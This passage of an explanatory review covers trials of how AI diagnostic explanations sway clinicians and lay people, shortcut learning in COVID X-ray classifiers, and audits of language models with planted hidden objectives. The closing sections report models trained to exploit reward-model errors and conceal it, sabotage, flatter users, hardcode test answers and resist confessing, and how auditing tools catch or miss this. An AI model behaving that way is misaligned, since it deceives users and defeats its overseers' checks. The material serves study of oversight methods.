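The whole advantage is 7.2 points. About 4.5 of those come from the one extra case GPT-4 got right, and the rest come from the radiologists being more willing to accept right answers.

GPT-4's accuracy varied with the format, and Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer (P = 0.016). This fits their greater acceptance of right advice. The researchers also looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without advice, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves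 out the cases where the format mattered most.

The list of five diagnoses was worse at preventing errors. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63.3% of the time if the explanation was right and 80.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete, so doctors stop looking for possibilities outside it. That may be true, but the comparison involves different cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases in this format and four in the step-by-step one. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. For the woman with the blind eye, the list began with "metastatic carcinoma", which is the wrong type of cancer but correctly suggests that a cancer has spread.

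Advice from GPT-4 improved the radiologists' performance, but GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists. Most combinations of people and AI in the earlier meta-analyses showed the same pattern.

### A persuasive reason for someone who can't judge it

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with the general public in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether moles in photographs were melanomas or harmless. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image classifier, which was right on ten and wrong on two. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint.

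Everyone saw the classifier's prediction. One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence, while the others also got a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The table shows how each kind of help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
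|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the classifier was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations made people more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. But when the classifier was wrong, the written explanation reduced accuracy significantly more than the plain prediction did (p = 0.035).

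People scored 69.7% alone and 75.8% with help, and would have scored 83.3% by always following the classifier, so more trust was not harmful on average. Based on the figures in the table, written explanations do better than the plain prediction as long as the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equal. Missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole, and most of the improvement came from harmless moles.

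Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the classifier was right, people gained about 12 points from poorly rated written explanations and about 9 from poorly rated heat maps or similar images. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people found vague or generic written explanations more convincing.

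The classifier misclassified one photograph of an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma. GPT-4V justified this by pointing out that the mole was asymmetrical, a standard warning sign that the participants had just read about in a tutorial. They could see the asymmetry in the photograph, but they didn't know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

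Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph alone. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI, that rate rose by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. The researchers conclude that the physicians relied on their training and resisted bad advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls their expertise a "firewall".

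The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this because the physicians' accuracy was too low to fall far. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway scores zero whether she copies the AI's wrong answer or gives her own. The physicians started at 11.5%, so they could have lost at most 11.5 points even if they had copied every wrong prediction. The lay participants started at about 70% and could lose much more. A better measure would be how often physicians switched to the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong.

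The physicians also seem to have been reluctant to accept correct advice. The researchers expected the AI to be right on about 79% of the photographs, but even with its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right on only about a third. If any of their three diagnoses counted, accuracy rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Many physicians probably added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. This is sensible caution, but it doesn't show that they could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

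The researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But this definition also covers people who didn't know the answer. Each participant saw two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong. A physician with an 11.5% chance of getting each one right would miss all of them about three quarters of the time, even if she ignored the AI. Students know less dermatology, so more of them would count as deferential for this reason alone.

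Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best" when they saw only the prediction. In the preprint, their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction to 4.4 in favour of the explanation, so the study doesn't establish which is better for clinicians.

Written explanations seemed to make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference. This benefit could matter even if a physician's first diagnosis doesn't improve, because a physician who is rightly unsure can ask for a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist. For lay people, the explanations made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

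### Planted errors and trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

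Physicians with the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone it was 18.3 points. These differences are averages over all six cases, but only three cases contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

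These physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output and were free to ignore the advice, but wrong advice still misled them. The result resembles the losses among the hospital clinicians who saw biased predictions with heat maps. But everyone in this trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians with the altered recommendations did worse than they would have alone. With only 22 physicians in each group, some of the gap may also reflect differences in skill.

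### Seeing the answer first

In the dermatology study, half of the participants judged each photograph before they saw the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer first and then reconsidered with it hidden. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy among lay people or physicians.

More people counted as deferential when the AI's answer came first. Among lay people the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group given written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the firewall. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. The definition of "deferential" also has the same problem here as in the comparison with students.

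The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to favour the opposite order. In that work, diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy when they saw its suggestions before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped when they saw them afterwards. Both findings may arise because advice probably has more influence on someone who hasn't made up her mind, which helps when the advice is right and harms when it is wrong. The better order would then depend on how good the AI is and how well the doctor does without it.

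Another approach is to tell the physician which advice to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which again came with planted errors. Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers derived the rating and the light by averaging across three language models from different families.

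A rating of this kind can direct a busy physician to the cases that need attention. It works only if the other models don't make the same mistakes, since a shared error would get a green light. Errors planted by researchers may be an easy test of this, because an error that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a gap in medical knowledge that other models share.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

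These experiments tested what explanations do to people's decisions, not whether the explanations were faithful.

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including parts of the prompt that are missing from its stated reasons. If the model writes out steps before answering, the answer depends on those steps too. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, describe this as extra space for computation, which can make answers more accurate. But the steps can help without fully explaining the answer. The paper cites several studies in which models' stated reasoning did not match the process behind their answers.

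Suppose a doctor gives a model a case with swollen lymph nodes and adds that a colleague suspects sarcoidosis. The model diagnoses sarcoidosis and cites the lymph nodes. If she deletes the colleague's opinion and asks again, the model diagnoses lymphoma and cites the same lymph nodes. Both explanations are medically reasonable, and neither mentions that the colleague's opinion decided the answer. She could discover this only by changing the input and comparing the answers.

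The order of the text also matters. In the published example from the radiology experiment, the "step-by-step" explanation begins with the diagnosis of melanoma and then lists the findings that support it. GPT-4 wrote the diagnosis before the reasons, so the written reasons could not have led to it. They may still match what the network computed internally, but the text is not evidence that they do.

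The written explanations in the dermatology study could not have been faithful reports of how the image classifier reached its diagnosis, because GPT-4V wrote them without access to the classifier's calculations. It received only the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, so it could only look for features that would fit that diagnosis. The researchers asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis from what it could see, and to list only criteria it was certain of. They acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

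Lack and colleagues point out that users of commercial products often don't see a model's full reasoning. They may see a summary from a smaller model, or just a status label such as "analysing". Even if the original steps were faithful, the summary might leave out the one that mattered.

### Reasons to check and reports of how the model works

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, although step-by-step text remains useful for improving accuracy and for moderation. They argue that such text makes a system appear to think, and that people who also believe the system knows more than they do may then let it replace their own judgement. This account fits the lay participants in the dermatology study quite well, but it fits the radiologists less well, since they were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after longer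 reasoning than after the short answer.

The recommendation also overlooks a use for explanations that doesn't require faithfulness. A written explanation can give a doctor reasons to check against the patient, or it can report how the model reached its answer. For the first purpose, even an invented justification can help if it lets the doctor confirm the answer, as Fok and Weld argued about verification. The explanation of the melanoma case gives a radiologist several claims to check, such as the masses in the liver, which she can confirm on the scan. She can also see that the explanation overstates the evidence when it lists the removal of the eye as "pathological confirmation", because the case description gives no result from the tissue.

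A diagnosis can be wrong even when the doctor has checked that every finding given for it is present, as with the uneven but harmless mole. To judge the diagnosis, the doctor has to know what else could cause the same findings and how common each cause is. This is probably the main reason a written explanation is more useful to a specialist than to a patient. Explanations could make the diagnosis easier to judge by naming the strongest alternative and a test that would distinguish the two.

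All of these trials test the first purpose. They score the person's final diagnosis, so an invented reason that leads to the right answer counts as much as a faithful one. The dermatologists who rated the written explanations also judged them against the photograph, not the classifier. To test the second purpose, researchers would have to change the model's input, as in the lymph node example, and see whether its stated reasons change to match.

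A hospital that wants to know whether its software is sound needs the second kind of explanation. Suppose the skin classifier had learned to call a mole a melanoma whenever the photograph included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. GPT-4V would still have received the label "melanoma" and described the mole's border and colour. Its explanation might have been accurate about the skin, and a dermatologist might have agreed with it, even though it didn't mention the ruler.

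## A COVID-19 X-ray classifier that relied on the wrong evidence

A developer needs to find a fault like the ruler before a hospital uses the model. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams missed such a fault. They trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, partly to help hospitals short of laboratory tests, and reported high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that networks built this way got most of their accuracy from shortcuts.

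Few X-rays of COVID patients were available, so developers combined collections. The positive images came from a public repository that gathered them from journal articles and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the lettering on the film, therefore predicted the diagnosis. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

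DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 images from the repository and 112,120 from the American hospital. They also built one that looked safer, using only images from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID images from several hospitals and 96,270 other images from a single hospital, collected over a different period. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports the AUROCs.

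| Training data | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since 0.5 is chance, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second about 60%.

### From a failed test to a suspect

A failed external test shows that something is wrong, but a developer still has to find out what. The networks might have been too complex. The disease might also have looked different in the two datasets, because journals tend to publish striking cases, whereas the Valencia patients were labelled using laboratory tests and some may have had normal-looking lungs.

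The researchers checked both possibilities. The gap remained with nine other network designs, including three that other teams had used for COVID-19, and with simpler models. It also remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. That left shortcuts as the most likely cause.

They then made heat maps with a method called Expected Gradients, which scores each pixel as

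importance = average of (pixel value − its value in a comparison image) × gradient

The average covers many comparison images and many blends of those images with the X-ray. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the corners of the image, arrows left over from journal figures, and laterality markers (letters that show which side of the body is which). On one positive X-ray, the map marked only the diaphragm.

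The second method generated counterfactual images, altered versions of an X-ray that ought to receive the opposite diagnosis. One network learned to make negative X-rays look positive, and another learned the reverse. Two other networks tried to tell the altered X-rays from real ones, which forced the first two to copy whatever distinguished the positive and negative collections. The first two also had to be able to convert each altered X-ray back into the original, which discouraged needless changes. They clouded or cleared the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently changed the laterality markers and the brightness of the image borders.

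These generators learned from the X-rays, not from the classifiers, so their changes show what a classifier *could* use. When the researchers tested their classifiers on the altered images, the predictions reliably switched to the opposite diagnosis. The changes must therefore have included most of what the classifiers relied on, but the images could not show how much each change mattered.

### Changing one thing at a time

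To find that out, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image and changed nothing else. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up into the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection. The table shows the classifier's output as probabilities, converted from the log odds given in the thesis.

| Edit | Before | After |
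|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved up | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

Any edit might disturb a network, so the researchers repeated each one with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more. A random sample of other X-rays showed the same pattern for both kinds of edit.

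The positive image still scored 98.8% with the wrong marker, so the classifier was also using other features. This may explain why external accuracy did not improve when the researchers removed the markers by cropping every X-ray to its central 75% and retrained the networks. They think the retrained networks relied on other shortcuts instead. The swaps had shown that the markers affected the classifier's output, but a developer who tried only cropping might have concluded that they were harmless.

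Changing the data worked better. The researchers trained new networks on positive and negative X-rays that the same Valencia hospitals had taken over the same period. This dataset was about a twentieth the size of the earlier Valencia one, but external AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The test images still came from the repository and the American hospital, so 0.80 is not a clean measure of how well the networks detect disease. The new networks' heat maps put more weight on the lungs but still showed some shortcuts.

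### What the developer needs to know

A developer needs an explanation that identifies the cause of a fault, predicts where the model will fail, and can be checked by changing the input or the data. The heat maps showed possible causes, and the edits and the new dataset tested them.

The direction of the X-ray beam illustrates how a classifier's failure can be predicted. In the Valencia dataset, the beam passed from front to back in 58% of images in the COVID collection and 5% of the others. In the other dataset, the figures were 26% and 40%. A network that learned from the Valencia data to associate front-to-back images with COVID should therefore do badly on the other dataset. The networks did perform badly there, although beam direction doesn't explain the whole drop.

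Other shortcuts would pass an external test. Men made up a larger share of the COVID patients in both datasets, and a classifier that used sex would gain accuracy on both without detecting any disease. Networks of the same design could predict a patient's sex and the beam direction from the X-ray, each with an AUROC of at least 0.949 on internal and external images. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that external testing alone may not be enough. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model could also have passed an external test.

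Imaging Technology News reported evidence that at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether anyone used it for patient care. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

### Whether heat maps found the fault

Several of the earlier teams had also made heat maps. According to DeGrave's thesis, they reported maps for one to three X-rays each and did not notice a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues looked at many more. They also had the advantage of suspecting the data before they began, so they knew that a highlighted letter was worth investigating. The case shows that heat maps can help confirm a suspicion, but leaves open whether they can reveal a fault that nobody suspects.

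A heat map can't reveal a network's faults if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this dependence. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. This network was more than 95% accurate on those images but no better than chance on new ones, so if heat maps reflect what a network has learned, its maps should look quite different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

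Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, the common method in medical imaging, passed both tests. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers the researchers scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network.

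Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value gave a mixed result. To see why, suppose an image has two pixels, the first white (*x*₁ = 1) and the second black (*x*₂ = 0), and a network's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

| | Trained weights (3, −2) | Scrambled weights (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −2 | −1, 4 |
| Gradient × pixel value | 3, 0 | −1, 0 |

The gradient changes completely, but the second map marks only the white pixel both times, and the change of sign disappears if the colours show only the size of each number. In the real experiment, people could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had scrambled many layers. Expected Gradients also multiplies by a difference in pixel values, so a white letter in a dark corner may stand out partly because it is white. The swapped markers are therefore better evidence than the maps.

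The outcome of the test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation marked the right object and passed. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless everywhere.

The test can only rule methods out, though some researchers take a pass as confirmation that a method's maps are correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new kind of image network, found that scrambling the weights changed the maps considerably, and concluded that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because different weights would produce different speckle.

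### Planted shortcuts that people had to find

A direct test needs a model with a known fault and people who don't know about it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For instance, they pasted the tag onto the X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to the class paired with that shortcut more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

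They then compared heat maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
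| Faulty and sound models on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A developer who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the model uses it. The maps mark the tag when the model relies on it (first row), but they also mark it, only somewhat less clearly, when the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps matched the tag better than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71).

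The last row simulates a developer who has no tagged images. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert her. On their scale, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps looked rather different, but she would need a sound model for comparison to notice this, and if she had one, she could simply use it instead. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

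In the second part of the study, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and gave the others no warning. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
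|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on an idea someone chose in advance, such as stripes. They were the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and they did so only after a warning. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation made people more doubtful of the model, lowering its rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. But a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using a model, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3.

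*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be able to detect them. Even if a shortcut makes a measurable difference to an explanation, a person still has to notice the difference and work out what it means.

### Asking dermatologists what changed

Counterfactual images let an expert notice things without being told what to look for. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used them to audit five programs that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. They describe the audit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) and its journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

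For each classifier, a generator turned a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Unlike the X-ray generators, these were trained together with the classifiers they were meant to explain. The researchers also modified the method so that each generator would change only features that moved its classifier's output in the intended direction. They discarded pairs that did not receive opposite labels and pairs with visible defects.

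Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which image was which. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then described every difference in their own words, so the researchers did not have to list suspected attributes in advance. Across thousands of images, this gave a count of how often each attribute changed and in which direction.

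Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for every program, and dermatologists use it too. One program, ModelDerm, treated darker moles as *less* dangerous in images taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. It had not been trained on any such images. The programs also responded to hair, to brown spots on the surrounding skin and to how pink the whole picture was. Some of these clues made one program rate a mole as more dangerous and another rate it as less dangerous. A heat map would be a poor way to find a pink tint, because the tint covers the entire image.

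To test the effect of tint alone, the researchers shifted only the colour of 20,260 images, and the programs' outputs changed as the image pairs had suggested. Pinker tints shifted the output of a program called DeepDerm towards benign and that of the Scanoma app towards malignant. A developer could predict from this that a new camera or different lighting would alter the results.

They could not edit most of the other attributes so cleanly. Darker surrounding skin, for example, tended to go with a malignant answer, but the generated images did not separate skin tone from poor lighting. If skin tone is the cause, the programs may raise more false alarms for people with dark skin, whereas if lighting is the cause, a better photograph might help. The method also depends on what dermatologists can see and describe, so it would miss patterns that only a network can detect.

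Even so, this is better evidence about unsuspected faults than any heat map has provided, because nobody had to think of the tint beforehand. It does not show how many faults the experts missed. A stricter test would plant shortcuts in programs and count how many the experts found. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar expert review at Google, with reviewers from several disciplines.

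### Better images and checks on the data

Newer generators make the pictures easier to judge. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging*, from 2025, reports that diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, have greatly improved resolution and quality. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, also from 2025, uses them on retinal scans with the aim of making changes that are minimal, realistic and meaningful. These aims are sensible for teaching students what a disease looks like. But a developer also needs the generator to reproduce the classifier's mistakes, and a changed letter in the corner of an X-ray, which could reveal such a mistake, is realistic but medically meaningless.

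The evidence from clinical images is still thin. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a 2026 review, describes diffusion methods with tools for detecting shortcuts, but their developers worked on standard benchmark pictures. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, includes a study in which generated changes in brain scans closely matched known disease patterns. That comparison is a good check on whether the images show the disease, but it doesn't test whether they would expose a shortcut.

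Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses small classifiers, called detectives, that each respond to one property, such as the sharpness of an image. If the sharpness detective can separate COVID X-rays from the rest, a diagnostic model could use sharpness as a shortcut too. By this test, sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was a shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

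*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large collection of X-rays and picks out some for a person to inspect. This would have been useful in 2020, when a few hours comparing the two collections might have revealed the lettering. Like the detectives, automatic checks cover only the properties somebody thought to include. A detective for sharpness would not reveal that one collection contained more men.

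## Searching a language model for a planted objective

The teams that built COVID classifiers could test them on X-rays with known answers. But people ask a language model about almost anything, so a fault may appear only in a few kinds of conversation that nobody thought to test, and a developer who asks the model about the fault may get a false denial. To compare ways of searching for such faults, researchers plant them, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did with hospital tags. They train a language model to behave in some unwanted way, give it to people or programs that don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the searchers find it.

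### A blind audit

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an audit of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The fault they planted imitates one that normal training could produce. Developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers, and then adjust the language model to score higher. If the reward model mistakenly scores answers too highly for recommending bottled water, the language model can learn to recommend it whether or not that helps the user. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward model's errors and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

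*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But the audit also used other techniques, including a new form of questioning in which the model writes the *user's* next message instead of a reply. A model that has learned not to reveal its objective as the assistant may reveal more when it writes as the user. The result therefore shows that a well-equipped team can find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the network contributed.

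Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and a team that knows the answer can't try again with different tools. An AI investigator can start from scratch as often as needed. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described one that uncovered a hidden goal in a challenge previously set for human teams. In one example, the investigator used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the model and found that it did.

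### What a developer needs from the search

Questioning a model takes little effort, so a tool for examining its internals is worth using only if it finds something that questioning would miss. The tool also has to produce few false leads, because each one takes time to rule out. Each finding has to imply a prediction that could be false. "The model's objective is to get a high reward" is hard to test, but "the model will recommend bottled water to people who ask about hiking" could easily be wrong. A developer should test the prediction before trying to repair the model.

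There is little evidence about false leads. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five models. A person working with an AI investigator identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and two benign models are a small sample. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

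### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench provides a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, including flattering the user and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

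The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
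| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all forms of questioning. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and the investigator received all the replies. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat (34.5% to 35.0%). It often failed to use them, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Most of the gain therefore came from asking more, and more varied, questions.

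Five tools used the network's internals. Two were forms of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. The other three were SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens reads the activations partway through the network as if they were about to produce a word. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another network's activations. The five tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model under investigation.

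| Behaviour planted using | Training against confession | Effect of tools that use internals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The gain in the first row, from 40.2% to 46.9%, is an average over five tools, including honesty steering, which fell 11 points below plain chat in that group, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group. Even in the first row, the best questioning tool did far better, finding the behaviour in 86.6% of runs.

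SAEs did help investigators find particular behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about proposed laws to regulate AI. In the easiest group, chat alone exposed this in 1 run out of 16, and adding SAEs raised that to 8. The SAE features were related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed. But SAEs weren't necessary to find it, since activation oracles did so in 14 runs and two of the questioning tools in 15.

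None of the tools that use the model's internals helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Prompting the model many times to write the user's next message let the investigator find it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, activation oracles and logit lens, which read activations on 50 fixed, general prompts. A behaviour that depends on who the user is might never have affected those activations, whereas the investigator could give the helper model hints about what to ask.

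An investigator can also fail to use a helpful reading. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. Its SAE features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Other tools led the investigator away from faults it would have found without them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. When the investigator read summaries of the Petri conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. With Petri available, it found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone, but it was better at finding models that gave in to users who were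 wrong. AuditBench's main score only partly reflects this harm, because a run with one right guess and nine false leads counts as a complete success.

### When the model explains itself truthfully, falsely or not at all

A tool may seem to help when the developer could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by setting in advance how truthful each model's explanations would be.

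Researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes/no questions about cars, films or breaches of a safety policy. Each question listed ten items of information, and each copy followed a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of them. Under one tree, the answer might be yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the copies learned to state the true reason after the answer, and a third learned to state a false reason based on other items, such as how far the user was trusted. The rest learned only to answer. The false explanations imitate the unfaithful ones that language models sometimes give without being trained to.

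An investigator saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. A second program applied that rule to 90 new questions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any tool can add:

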